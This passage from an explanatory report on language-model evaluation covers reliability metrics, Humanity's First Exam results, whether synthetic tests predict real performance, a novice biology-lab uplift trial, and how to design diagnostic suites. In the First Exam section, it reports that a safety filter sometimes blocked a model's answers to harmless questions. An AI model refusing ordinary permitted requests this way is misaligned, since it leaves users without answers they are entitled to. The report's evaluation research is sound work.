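Such estimates are very rough for a single item. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), even an unbroken run of successes doesn't show that the true probability of success is one, and six successes in six attempts are compatible with a rate as low as 61%. Averages over hundreds of items are much steadier.

*Claw-Eval* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on performance and pass^k as a lower bound. These bounds hold for repeated attempts under the same conditions, but better elicitation might still raise a low pass@k. A high pass@k can also come from luck. Someone who guesses at random on a four-option question has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Even when the successes are real, they are of little use unless someone can tell which answer is right.

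### When failures cluster

Two hypothetical models both average 95% on 100 questions. One has a 5% chance of failing any question. The other always solves 95 of them and never solves the remaining five. The first has a pass@4 of 99.999% and a pass^4 of 81%, while the second scores 95% on both.

The second model is more consistent, but asking it again or taking a majority vote among its answers doesn't help. Voting would correct nearly all of the first model's errors. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore need different remedies, and a tester who makes one attempt per question can't tell them apart.

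Real models vary in how consistently they solve tasks. On the realistic coding tasks in *SWE Atlas* (2026), pass@3 scores were two to three times as high as pass^3 scores, so models solved many tasks in some attempts but not all three. In one group of analytical tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, so it solved each task either every time or never.

Different models can also fail the same task repeatedly. In Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), models were asked whether two more white books would fit on a library shelf shown in a photograph. The books would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each said on all three attempts that there was too little space.

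### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities on questions that most people find easy. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 prompts in 136 families. Each family has an original question, the seed, and three variants that test the same skill with different names, wording or pictures. In one prompt, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. About 58% of the prompts include an image.

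The team tested 18 models, with six attempts at each prompt and no tools. Their strictest measure, family pass^4, is the chance that a model gets all four variants right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. These are the five models that did best on it, and two others:

| Model | One attempt | At least one of four | All four | All 16 in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
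| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98% on single attempts but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed on every attempt at every variant in a task family. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single attempts and by 29.4 points on whole families. A safety filter that sometimes blocked Claude's answers to harmless questions accounts for 4.4 points of the larger gap.

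GPT-6.2 Astra's failures are almost entirely clustered on a dozen or so prompts, which it fails nearly every time. It rarely fails the rest. If its failures were random, a 97.8% success rate per attempt would give 16 successes in a row only about 70% of the time, and it did much better than that. With less thinking, its pass@4 was also 97.9%, but its pass^4 was only 90.7% and its family score 74.3%. The extra thinking removed the occasional failures but not the persistent ones.

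Most of the persistent errors involve images. Visual perception accounts for 73% of wrong answers across the 18 models, mainly misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and miscounted objects (23%). A language model assigned these causes, though a second one agreed in 84% of cases. Thinking helped much less on visual tasks. With less thinking, Gemini 4 Carbon's family score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 on vision.

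Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely fail elementary tasks for lack of capability, since nearly all of them solve nearly every task family at least once in 16 attempts. That standard is very easy to meet, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with thinking off reached 89% on it while getting only 38% of single attempts right. On average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 comes from prompts that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and those attempts give no evidence that the model can solve them.

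The other prompts in the same families provide better support. For each of the top 12 models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one prompt, and the model solved the other three every time. The model presumably has most of the skill and fails because of something in that one prompt. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which had 78 wrong answers out of 108, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three prompts combined. Objects that partly hide one another repeatedly cause errors, and they may be an auxiliary demand.

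The exam doesn't show that people are more reliable than the best models. Four people answered each seed once, without tools, and 90.8% of their answers were right. That figure is probably a little high, because the team used the same answers to discard seeds that fewer than three of the four had solved. Nobody answered the variants or repeated a question. If errors were independent, someone who was right 90.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true figure could be very different, because people's mistakes cluster too.

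### Questions kept because a model failed

Before the exam, the team tried each candidate seed four times on each of five calibration models and kept it only if at least one of the 20 attempts failed. The team filtered the variants in a similar way, using seven models.

This is a sensible way to find faults because it concentrates effort on questions that models still struggle with, and the surviving questions show that particular weaknesses exist. But it also means the exam can't be used to estimate how often models fail on simple tasks in general.

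Suppose models fail each of 100 simple questions half the time and never fail another 9,900, so their overall failure rate is 0.5%. A filter that removes the questions every model always solves would leave only those 100, and the models would fail half the time on the resulting exam. If the original pool had contained only 1,000 questions, including the same 100, the overall failure rate would have been 5%, but the exam and its scores would have been the same. To estimate how often models fail simple questions in general, a tester would have to sample such questions from actual use and keep the ones that every model solves.

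Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts are not a uniform sample of everyday queries, and they note that 16 of the 18 models came out after they finished collecting prompts. None of the 18 was a calibration model, so the filter didn't directly select questions that these models had failed. But newer models can share weaknesses with older ones, so the 18 models probably fail more often on the exam than on simple questions in general.

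Comparisons between models are safer because all of them answer the same questions, but the choice of calibration models may still matter. By the end there were three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share the weaknesses of earlier models from the same company, the exam contains more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models, which might explain part of OpenAI's lead. The 73% of errors attributed to vision also depends on which questions the team wrote and which ones it kept.

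Other tests filter their questions more severely. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, excluded any question that a leading model could answer, which guaranteed low scores at its launch (Texas A&M University, 2026). Rojas (2026) reports that Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of AI reliability, also has a public contest, open until December 15, for everyday questions that models still get wrong. If future editions use these questions, a low score on a new edition won't mean that models have stopped improving.

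A test built around the weaknesses of one generation of models can quickly become outdated. SimpleBench consists of over 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, many of them trick questions. Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* notes that the benchmark's makers meant the questions to challenge the models of the time. The human baseline was 83.7%, while OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025 the best model had reached 76.4%, and Claude Fable later scored 81.9%. A year after the 76.4% result, SimpleBench had struck out the words "Still Surpasses" from its heading about human reasoning and frontier models, along with the claim that people outperformed every model tested. The baseline came from only nine people, so their 1.8-point lead over Claude Fable is uncertain.

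### Jagged capability

In the same month as the First Exam, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's Claude, and a computer can check every step. Kelly and colleagues contrast such achievements with their exam, on which models of the same generation miscount overlapping objects. Researchers call a system's capability "jagged" when it succeeds at things people find extremely hard and fails at things they find easy.

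The same pattern appears within a single profession. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses the term for the company's own coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that these agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involved in running finished models.

Some of the contrast between theorems and counting comes from scoring. A model needs to prove a theorem only once, and the checking program rejects every failed attempt, so the result reflects the model's best performance. The First Exam's main measure requires all 16 of 16 attempts to succeed. But scoring can't explain the prompts that GPT-6.2 Astra always gets wrong, or the results of *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which tests what people infer from a picture at a glance. People passed 93.1% of its questions, compared with 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra.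 The same model got 96.8% of single attempts right on the First Exam, so questions that are easy for people can differ widely in how hard they are for a model.

If a model fails an elementary task but passes an exam whose answers may be in its training data, its success on the exam may be shallower than it looks. We would similarly suspect copying if a person who couldn't count eight keys handed in a number theory proof. This suspicion isn't reasonable when a model proves a new theorem, because there was no existing proof to copy, and a proof that passes the check is correct however the model found it.

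The alternative is that abilities in models don't build on one another in the order they do in people, and that miscounting the objects in a picture is no evidence of how well a model does mathematics. The First Exam gives this view some support. Even within a family of prompts, failing one only weakly predicted failing the others, so a failure is unlikely to predict much about a skill as distant as proving theorems. People and models also found different things hard. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right.

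That seems broadly correct for errors of perception, but some elementary errors may have wider consequences. In 8% of wrong answers on the First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the detail that had changed. The same error could produce a wrong answer to a hard problem that resembles a famous one. Some smaller models worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different answer, which could happen at the end of any task.

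An elementary failure also matters directly for any job that includes the failed step, especially a long job in which small errors add up. An employer can safely assume that a mathematician can count boxes in a photograph, but has to test a model's counting separately, and more than once on each photograph.

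## Whether narrow tasks predict performance on real ones

Nobody can test a model on every job that users might give it, so testers hope that scores on narrow tasks will predict its performance on the rest. Predictive validity is how well they do so. It differs from construct validity because a test can predict well without measuring the ability it is named after. For example, a model's release date would probably predict most benchmark scores quite well, even though it doesn't measure any ability.

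### How to measure a prediction

The usual method is to give several models both the narrow test and a real task, and then compare the two rankings. Here are invented scores for five models on a lookup test and on questions about long contracts:

| Model | Lookup score | Contract score | Lookup rank | Contract rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 71% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 90% | 78% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
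| C | 75% | 60% | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 52% | 31% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 40% | 44% | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is 1 when the rankings are identical, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models without ties, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

The lookup test separates the three better models from the two worse ones, but its top scorer is not the best model for contracts. The sample of five models is also very small. Of the 120 ways to rank them, 8 give a correlation of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would reach that level about 7% of the time.

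Now suppose all five models score 100% on the lookup test. There is no order to compare with the contract scores, so the correlation is undefined. If the scores are 99% and 100%, the order mostly reflects luck. Such a test may still be useful for catching a broken model, because a failure would stand out.

### Needles in long texts

The needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one odd sentence (the needle) in a long text, has this problem. The tester can vary the text's length and the needle's position. The test is easy to build at any length, and many developers used it to show that their models could handle long documents.

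*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested 59 models on seven kinds of long-text task. One kind was synthetic, and the others included summarising novels and legal documents, answering questions about books, and writing answers with citations. For 35 models trained to follow instructions, the paper correlated scores on synthetic tasks with scores on the realistic ones, using texts of 128,000 tokens. No synthetic task had an average correlation above 0.8.

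Most models scored either perfectly or close to zero on the plain needle test. These are the results for seven of them at the full length:

| Model | Needle test | Questions with retrieved passages | Answers with citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 70.2 | 44.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 | 56.2 | 7.5 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 100 | 57.3 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 59.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2 7B | 100 | 47.4 | 2.4 |
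| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36.2 | 71.1 | 43.6 |
| Qwen2 57B | 36.0 | 12.7 | 1.1 |

Five models tied on the needle test, although their citation scores ranged from 2.4 to 44.3. The two models that failed the test missed by the same margin, but one was among the best on the remaining tasks and the other was the worst.

Harder variants of the needle-in-a-haystack test predicted performance on real tasks better. One surrounds the needle with similar sentences that contain wrong answers, and models' scores on it were spread out between 0 and 100%. Questions over retrieved passages were better predictors still, perhaps because every passage is related to the question and could mislead the model.

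*HELMET* calls the correlations for the plain test weak, which is a little harsh for values that approach 0.8. With 35 models, a measured correlation of 0.8 is compatible with a true one of roughly 0.6 to 0.9. Two of the realistic tasks, writing answers with citations and learning a new task from thousands of examples, correlated poorly with the other categories, so no single narrow test could have predicted performance on all the realistic tasks.

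Using a long text also takes more than finding facts in it. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) puts the evidence at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between, which makes the evidence as easy to find as possible. It still reports that longer inputs hurt performance. A needle test cannot detect that loss because it only requires the model to retrieve a fact.

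### Long-text tests in 2026

Harder tests similar to the needle test are now common. *LongBench Pro* (2026) lists RULER, a collection of needle variants and other synthetic tasks, and OpenAI's MRCR, in which the model must reproduce the response to a particular one of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation. *Uncertainty-gated selection for block-sparse attention* (2026) adds BABILong. It describes such tests as useful because their failures are easy to interpret, but cites *HELMET* for the view that they don't predict performance on real tasks.

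The harder variants also lose their diagnostic value over time. *CoPE* (2026), which compares ways of encoding word positions, found that every method was nearly perfect on RULER's needle tests at 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, including the version with distracting needles, which had been one of the better predictors in 2024. The methods still differed considerably on realistic tasks. On another synthetic test, in which models must find a number in a long list, scores were about 35% at every length from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, even though length was meant to control the test's difficulty.

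A newer study gets much better predictions from synthetic tests. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Decomposition Perspective to Long-context Reasoning for LLMs*, scattered labelled questions through long documents. In the simplest task, the model has to find certain labels and answer the questions attached to them. Others add misleading labels, spread the clues over several documents or require a calculation with the answers. The team gave these tasks to 11 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and compared the results with average scores on three realistic benchmarks:

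| Synthetic test | Correlation with realistic benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Finding labelled questions | 0.95 |
| The same with misleading labels | 0.94 |
| Calculating with the answers | 0.94 |
| Combining several documents | 0.91 |
| Logical conditions on where labels occur | 0.77 |
| GSM-infinite (existing test) | 0.70 |
| OOLONG-synth (existing test) | 0.17 |

Scores on the simplest task ranged from 5% to 74%, so the models differed enough for a correlation to show. But when four tests predict equally well, they may all be measuring the same thing. The 7-billion-parameter models came last on nearly everything, and general ability or size could explain much of the agreement. With so few models, the correlations are also uncertain, and the 0.17 for OOLONG-synth is compatible with a true value as high as 0.7.

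Training experiments provide better evidence that the skills matter. Xiao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 4,000 of their synthetic items, and its average score on six long-text benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 54.0%. QwenLong-L1-32B, which its developers had trained for long texts by other means, averaged 47.2%. Training on the narrow tasks therefore improved performance on other tests, although some of the six, such as MRCR, are also synthetic.

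How well a test predicts also depends on what it is meant to predict. Across six models in the same study, rankings on MRCR correlated at about 0.9 with rankings on LongBench v2, a set of questions about long documents, but only at about 0.1 with those on BrowseCompLong. *TrajLong* (2026) reports a similar split for agents, which act over many steps. MRCR correlated positively with BrowseComp, a web research test (0.72), but negatively with two coding benchmarks. CorpusQA, which requires combining evidence from many places, correlated positively with both coding benchmarks (0.70 and 0.50).

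The *TrajLong* figures come from only five variants of one 14-billion-parameter model, though it makes sense that web research relies more on finding things and coding more on combining them. Two unrelated rankings of five models have a correlation of 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The study compares at least three long-text tests with eight agent benchmarks, and in 24 comparisons, chance alone would produce about three correlations that high.

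### Tracing code in place of stories

La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2025), in *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models*, are more optimistic about synthetic tests. They wrote five pairs of tasks, each with a story and code that share the same structure. In a story, Ana might have 3 apples and Ben 5, and Ana then gives Ben 2. The code would set *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, subtract 2 from *a* and add 2 to *b*. In both, the model must work out the final amounts without running a program.

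The team gave the pairs to GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. For three of the pairs, they varied the number of operations from 10 to 50. In most cases accuracy fell similarly on the code and on the story. The team concluded that code is often a good proxy for the story and takes much less work to produce.

The prediction here is about how one model's accuracy changes as a task gets longer, whereas *HELMET*'s is about which of many models is best. Accuracy on almost any two tasks that get harder with length will decline together. The stories are also constrained synthetic tasks, since they list exchanges with exact quantities in everyday words. The study therefore mainly shows that models handle the same rules similarly in two notations. It doesn't show that tracing code predicts how well a model would follow an actual stock record, with its missing entries and ambiguous abbreviations.

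Even between the code and story versions of a task, results did not always match. When only part of the code mattered to the answer, GPT-4o did well on short programs but fell to zero on long ones, with no comparable drop on the stories. On harder sorting items, the code version unexpectedly became easier for GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Memorisation may explain some of this. In separate tests, GPT-3.5-Turbo often stopped tracing a sorting program when the list was long and just wrote out the numbers in order. Older GPT and Llama models did well on famous algorithms but much worse on slight variations. For example, they could trace the Fibonacci sequence but not the less familiar Padovan sequence, even though the code was almost the same. A code task is therefore a poor proxy if the model can recognise the program and skip the steps.

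### A toy task that missed the problem

Training a large model to see whether a new architecture works is expensive, so architecture designers need predictions more than most testers do. For years they used associative recall, in which a model looks up a value by its key, as a cheaper test.

Several designs that avoid attention solved this task perfectly. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. A convolution needs less computation. It weights each earlier token by its distance back, and these weights stay fixed after training. Gated convolutions such as Hyena also multiply the result by another transformation of the input. Their success at recall suggested that they could match attention on real text.

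Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the same text. They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. The best gated convolutions still had perplexity up to 2.1 points higher than attention models.

The team then looked for the tokens responsible. If an article mentions Marta Quill and "Marta" appears again later, a model can predict "Quill" by recalling the earlier pair. The team called a token a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the text but had been rare in training. The rarity condition excluded pairs like "of the", which a model could predict without looking back. Only 6.4% of tokens met both conditions.

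These are the perplexities of two of the smaller models:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 |
| Hyena | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 |

The logarithm of perplexity is an average over tokens, so the contribution of the recall tokens is their share of the text times the difference in logarithms:

0.064 × ln(5.00 / 2.16) ≈ 0.054.

The overall difference is ln(11.60 / 11.01) ≈ 0.052. Hyena was slightly better on all tokens other than the recall tokens, so recall accounts for its entire deficit. Across the designs without attention, recall explained 82% of the gap on average. An attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model twenty times its size on the recall tokens.

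The toy task tested the right skill, but its result was wrong. It had one query per item, always at the end, and usually fewer than 50 different symbols. In real text, a model may have to recall a surname, a date and a place name within a few lines, each at an unpredictable distance from its first mention and from a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens.

Arora and colleagues built these features into a new version, multi-query associative recall, with a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. They compared networks of different widths, where width is how many numbers the network uses to represent each token. Attention with a width of 64 solved the task at every length from 64 to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions did not get above 90% accuracy unless their width was at least the sequence length.

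The reason seems to be that a convolution's weights depend on distance, but the distance between a key and its repetition varies from pair to pair. Attention can find a matching key at any distance, while a convolution has to provide for every distance that might occur, which takes a wider network as the text gets longer.

The team checked this explanation by adding attention to a simple convolutional model only at tokens that had appeared earlier in the text. In a model with about 360 million parameters, this closed 85% of the gap on recall tokens, while adding attention at randomly chosen tokens closed none of it. Fixing the weakness found with the repaired task therefore also improved predictions on real text, which a correlation between scores could not have established.

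### Training settings and hidden mechanisms

The new task could still mislead people about particular designs. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, ran it more than 3,000 times with different settings, focusing on the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes a network's weights. Attention worked over a wide range of learning rates. Hyena and the state-space model Mamba scored near zero at most of them and did very well only in a narrow range, which the few values tried in *Zoology* could miss.

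With a suitable learning rate, Mamba solved the task even when the sequence was much longer than the model's width. Some of the reported inability was therefore due to poor training, much as a finished model can seem incapable because of poor elicitation. But Hyena still did worse than attention at small widths, so some of the difference was real.

Depth also mattered. Attention solved the task easily with two layers, but with one layer it did no better than guessing, while a well-tuned Mamba succeeded. A tester who used only one-layer networks would have wrongly ranked Mamba above attention. Practical models have dozens of layers, so the two-layer comparison is presumably more relevant.

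Two designs can also get similar scores by different methods. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Aryaman Arora and colleagues replaced a key in the input with a wrong one, so the network could no longer find the answer. They then restored the network's original internal activity one position at a time. If restoring it at the value's position brought the answer back, the network must have stored the link between key and value there.

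Attention stored the link between a key and its value at the value and looked it up later. Mamba, which came fairly close to attention's score, mostly did the association and the lookup together in one layer. It could not learn the task without a small convolution that covers only a few neighbouring tokens. These differences could affect how well a score carries over to longer texts, because earlier theoretical work found that Mamba's kind of direct retrieval has less capacity. But the team found the same mechanisms in their more language-like version of the task, in which keys and values need not be adjacent, so the simpler task was a reasonable guide to how each design works.

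### From one task to a suite

A suite of tasks should miss less than a single task. Poli and colleagues tested 21 model designs on six small tasks, including the multi-query version of recall, compressing a sequence into one token and memorising fixed facts. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and compared each design's average score on the six tasks with its perplexity on real text for a given amount of computing.

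As successive improvements to Hyena raised its average score, its perplexity fell almost linearly. An improved version of Mamba showed the same pattern. The relation was noisier across different design families, so the suite is more dependable for deciding whether a change improves an existing design than for choosing between unrelated ones. Scores on the memorisation task did not predict perplexity, probably because all the designs scored about the same.

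When the team trained models on individual bytes instead of tokens, the ranking of the designs changed, and attention did clearly worse than the alternatives. A small task that had correctly predicted the ranking for tokens would therefore have been wrong for bytes.

### The Long Range Arena

An older suite, the Long Range Arena, misled researchers about the transformer, the most widely used architecture. It has six tasks, most with inputs of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens. In one, the network has to evaluate nested lists such as [MAX 2 [MIN 7 4] 1], which equals 4. In another, it has to classify a film review as positive or negative, reading one character at a time. In a third, it has to determine whether a line connects two points in a picture, which it receives as a string of pixels.

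Transformers trained from scratch on these tasks averaged about 54%, and on the longest, Path-X, they did no better than guessing. The state-space model S4 averaged 86%. Many researchers took this as evidence that transformers are poor at connecting distant parts of an input, even though pretrained transformers were already good at summarising long texts and completing code.

In *Never Train from Scratch*, Amos, Berant and Gupta (2023) changed only the start of training. Before teaching a transformer to give the answers, they trained it to predict missing or upcoming tokens in the task's own training inputs. Without extra data, this raised the average for transformers of the original size to about 82%, and accuracy on Path-X from chance to 88%. A larger transformer with a newer way of encoding positions averaged 86.2%, compared with 86.1% for S4 trained in the usual way.

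Amos and colleagues found that the gain persisted when both methods used the same amount of computing, so extra computing does not explain it. The original scores had correctly measured how well each architecture learns from labelled answers alone. But practical language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of text, and most of the difference between the architectures disappeared once the test included a similar step.

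### From written biology tests to the laboratory

A test can differ much more from the real task when people do that task with a model's help. Testers long relied mainly on written questions to judge whether AI could enable untrained people to produce dangerous viruses.

Models have outscored experts on some biology benchmarks. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, compared 27 models on eight sets of questions. One set, the Virology Capabilities Test, contains questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the test's questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts.

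*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI did better on written biology tasks than novices with only the internet, and better than experts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the advantage extends to physical work. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, they worked without human guidance, using harmless materials, on five tasks that represent the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks.

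Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a companion study, experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, the first of the three tasks, compared with 55.3% in the group without AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The AI group also had more people than the other group at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked.

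So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so AI may still have helped. The forecasters' figures imply that AI would make success 2.25 times as likely. The trial's range for that ratio was 0.24 to 2.62, so the forecast could still be right about the relative benefit, but the forecasters clearly misjudged how hard the work would be for both groups. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

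Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why written tests may have overstated the benefit. Experts write the test questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may miss a wrong answer. Much laboratory skill is also easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Part of the problem was that the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials.

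Participants may also have used the models poorly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, for instance. But people who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, which is some evidence that too little use was not the problem. Beginners with AI did well in the written study, so the prediction seems to fail mostly because answering questions differs from doing weeks of practical work, rather than because people struggle to use the model.

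METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by one of the people who ran the trial, likewise reports that before the trial, models had beaten experts on written questions, but nobody knew how much this would help a novice in the lab. The trial cannot settle this question for current models, which are more than a year newer than those tested, and its participants had only four hours of training in using AI.

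Even laboratory success is a proxy for the outcome people fear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit.

### When prediction works

A test needs a spread of scores to predict performance on the real task, but a spread is not enough. The Long Range Arena separated architectures by more than 30 points, and the virology questions separated o3 from the experts by more than 20, yet both gave a misleading picture of the target. The Long Range Arena differed from its target in how the networks learned. The virology questions differed in who had to do the work, and with what.

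The predictions that held up best were those that extrapolated least from the tests. Multi-query recall predicted how well a design would recall names and phrases in ordinary text, and the six-task suite predicted the perplexity of closely related designs. Neither result is much evidence of whether a finished model would be good at customer service or payroll.

Starting from the real task also helped. The first recall task was based on an idea of what language models need, and it left out several things that turned out to matter. *Zoology* started with errors on real text, identified the tokens that caused them, and changed the toy task until it reproduced the same failures. For the payroll, the equivalent would be to collect mistakes models have made on actual payrolls and build the narrow test around the most common kind.

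A correlation between scores on a narrow task and a real one is more convincing if changing the skill also changes performance on the real task, as it did when *Zoology* added attention and when Xiao and colleagues trained a model on their synthetic items. Otherwise, the size or age of the models could explain both scores.

Finally, a narrow task chosen because it correlates well with real performance will usually predict less accurately for new models. If a tester tries thirty narrow tasks and keeps the three that best match the real scores, some of that match is luck. *HELMET* kept synthetic tasks because they correlated well with its realistic ones. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but measuring how well those tasks predict performance requires models that weren't used to choose them.

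## How to design and read a diagnostic suite

Few published tests of language models come with the checks needed to read a score as a bound. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviews 445 papers that introduced a new test or substantially changed an old one. They were drawn from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences, most of them from 2018 to 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened those, and 29 experts read the papers that remained and chose the final set.

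About 78% of these papers defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Around 41% used constructed tasks at least in part, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world ones. About 32% compared models with a human baseline, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These counts depend on judgement. When two experts coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without a conference paper.

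Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define what the test measures, and measure its parts separately.
2. Keep other demands, such as a strict answer format, out of the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task.
4. State the limitations of any reused material.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by holding some items back.
6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors.
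8. Explain why the test is a valid measure.

Designers can easily overlook whether test items are representative. Mathematics exams that ban calculators, for example, use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score on them doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 NeurIPS keynote, Melanie Mitchell draws six principles from research on babies and animals. She advises researchers to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in machines, run controls for rival explanations, and test variations of each item. She also advises them to be curious about how a system gets its answers, separate competence from performance, and study failures, including negative results.

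In one of her examples, a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill, and nearly all of them then reached for the puppet that had helped it rather than the one that had pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, but only in the helping scene. When they moved the bounce to the other scene, infants seemed to prefer the puppet from that scene instead. The original study's lead author replied with new experiments, and in 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

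Both lists recommend varied items, error analysis and controls for irrelevant demands. Bean and colleagues add definitions, sampling, statistics and precautions against contamination. Mitchell puts more weight on rival explanations of success, and on researchers repeating and challenging each other's experiments. Neither list specifies which pattern of scores would support an upper or a lower bound, so a worked example helps.

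### A suite for changing facts

An equipment-hire company keeps one long log of where its tools are and wants a model to answer questions about the log. The target capability is keeping track of changing facts in a long document.

The tester writes down the claim before writing any test items, so that they can't adjust it later to fit the scores. In this example, the claim is that a model given a log of up to 100,000 tokens, in which up to 16 changes affect a tool's location, will give the correct final location at least 90% of the time. The model must do this in one answer and without other software. The claim doesn't cover logs that contradict themselves.

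Next comes a list of other reasons why a model might succeed or fail, each with a check:

| Result | Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The model repeats the last room mentioned with the tool | Add mentions that change nothing, such as cancelled moves |
| Success | The answer is always near the end | Put the last relevant change anywhere in the log |
| Success | The model has practised on this generator | Keep some kinds of change secret |
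| Failure | The model can't find the right sentences in a long text | Ask about a tool that never moves |
| Failure | The model misunderstands the wording or answer format | Use a short log with one change |
| Failure | The model runs out of space | Raise the limit and count unfinished answers |

The generator keeps a table of tools and eight rooms. It draws random changes, updates the table after each one, and turns the changes into sentences among unrelated entries about deliveries and staff. A very short log might read:

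The drill is in Room 4. The saw is in Room 7. The drill moves to Room 2. The drill and the saw swap places. The manager cancels a plan to move the drill to Room 5.

The drill ends up in Room 7. A model that repeated the last room mentioned with the drill would answer Room 5.

As in the payroll example, the tester proves that the items are solvable by using a second program and testing the checker with some trial answers. Someone who hasn't seen the generator's code should write the second program, which should work only from the finished log. If the two programs give different answers, one of them has a bug or the text is ambiguous. This check would have caught the unsolvable River Crossing puzzles. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* warns that flawed items can also change which model looks best.

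### Controls, length and secrecy

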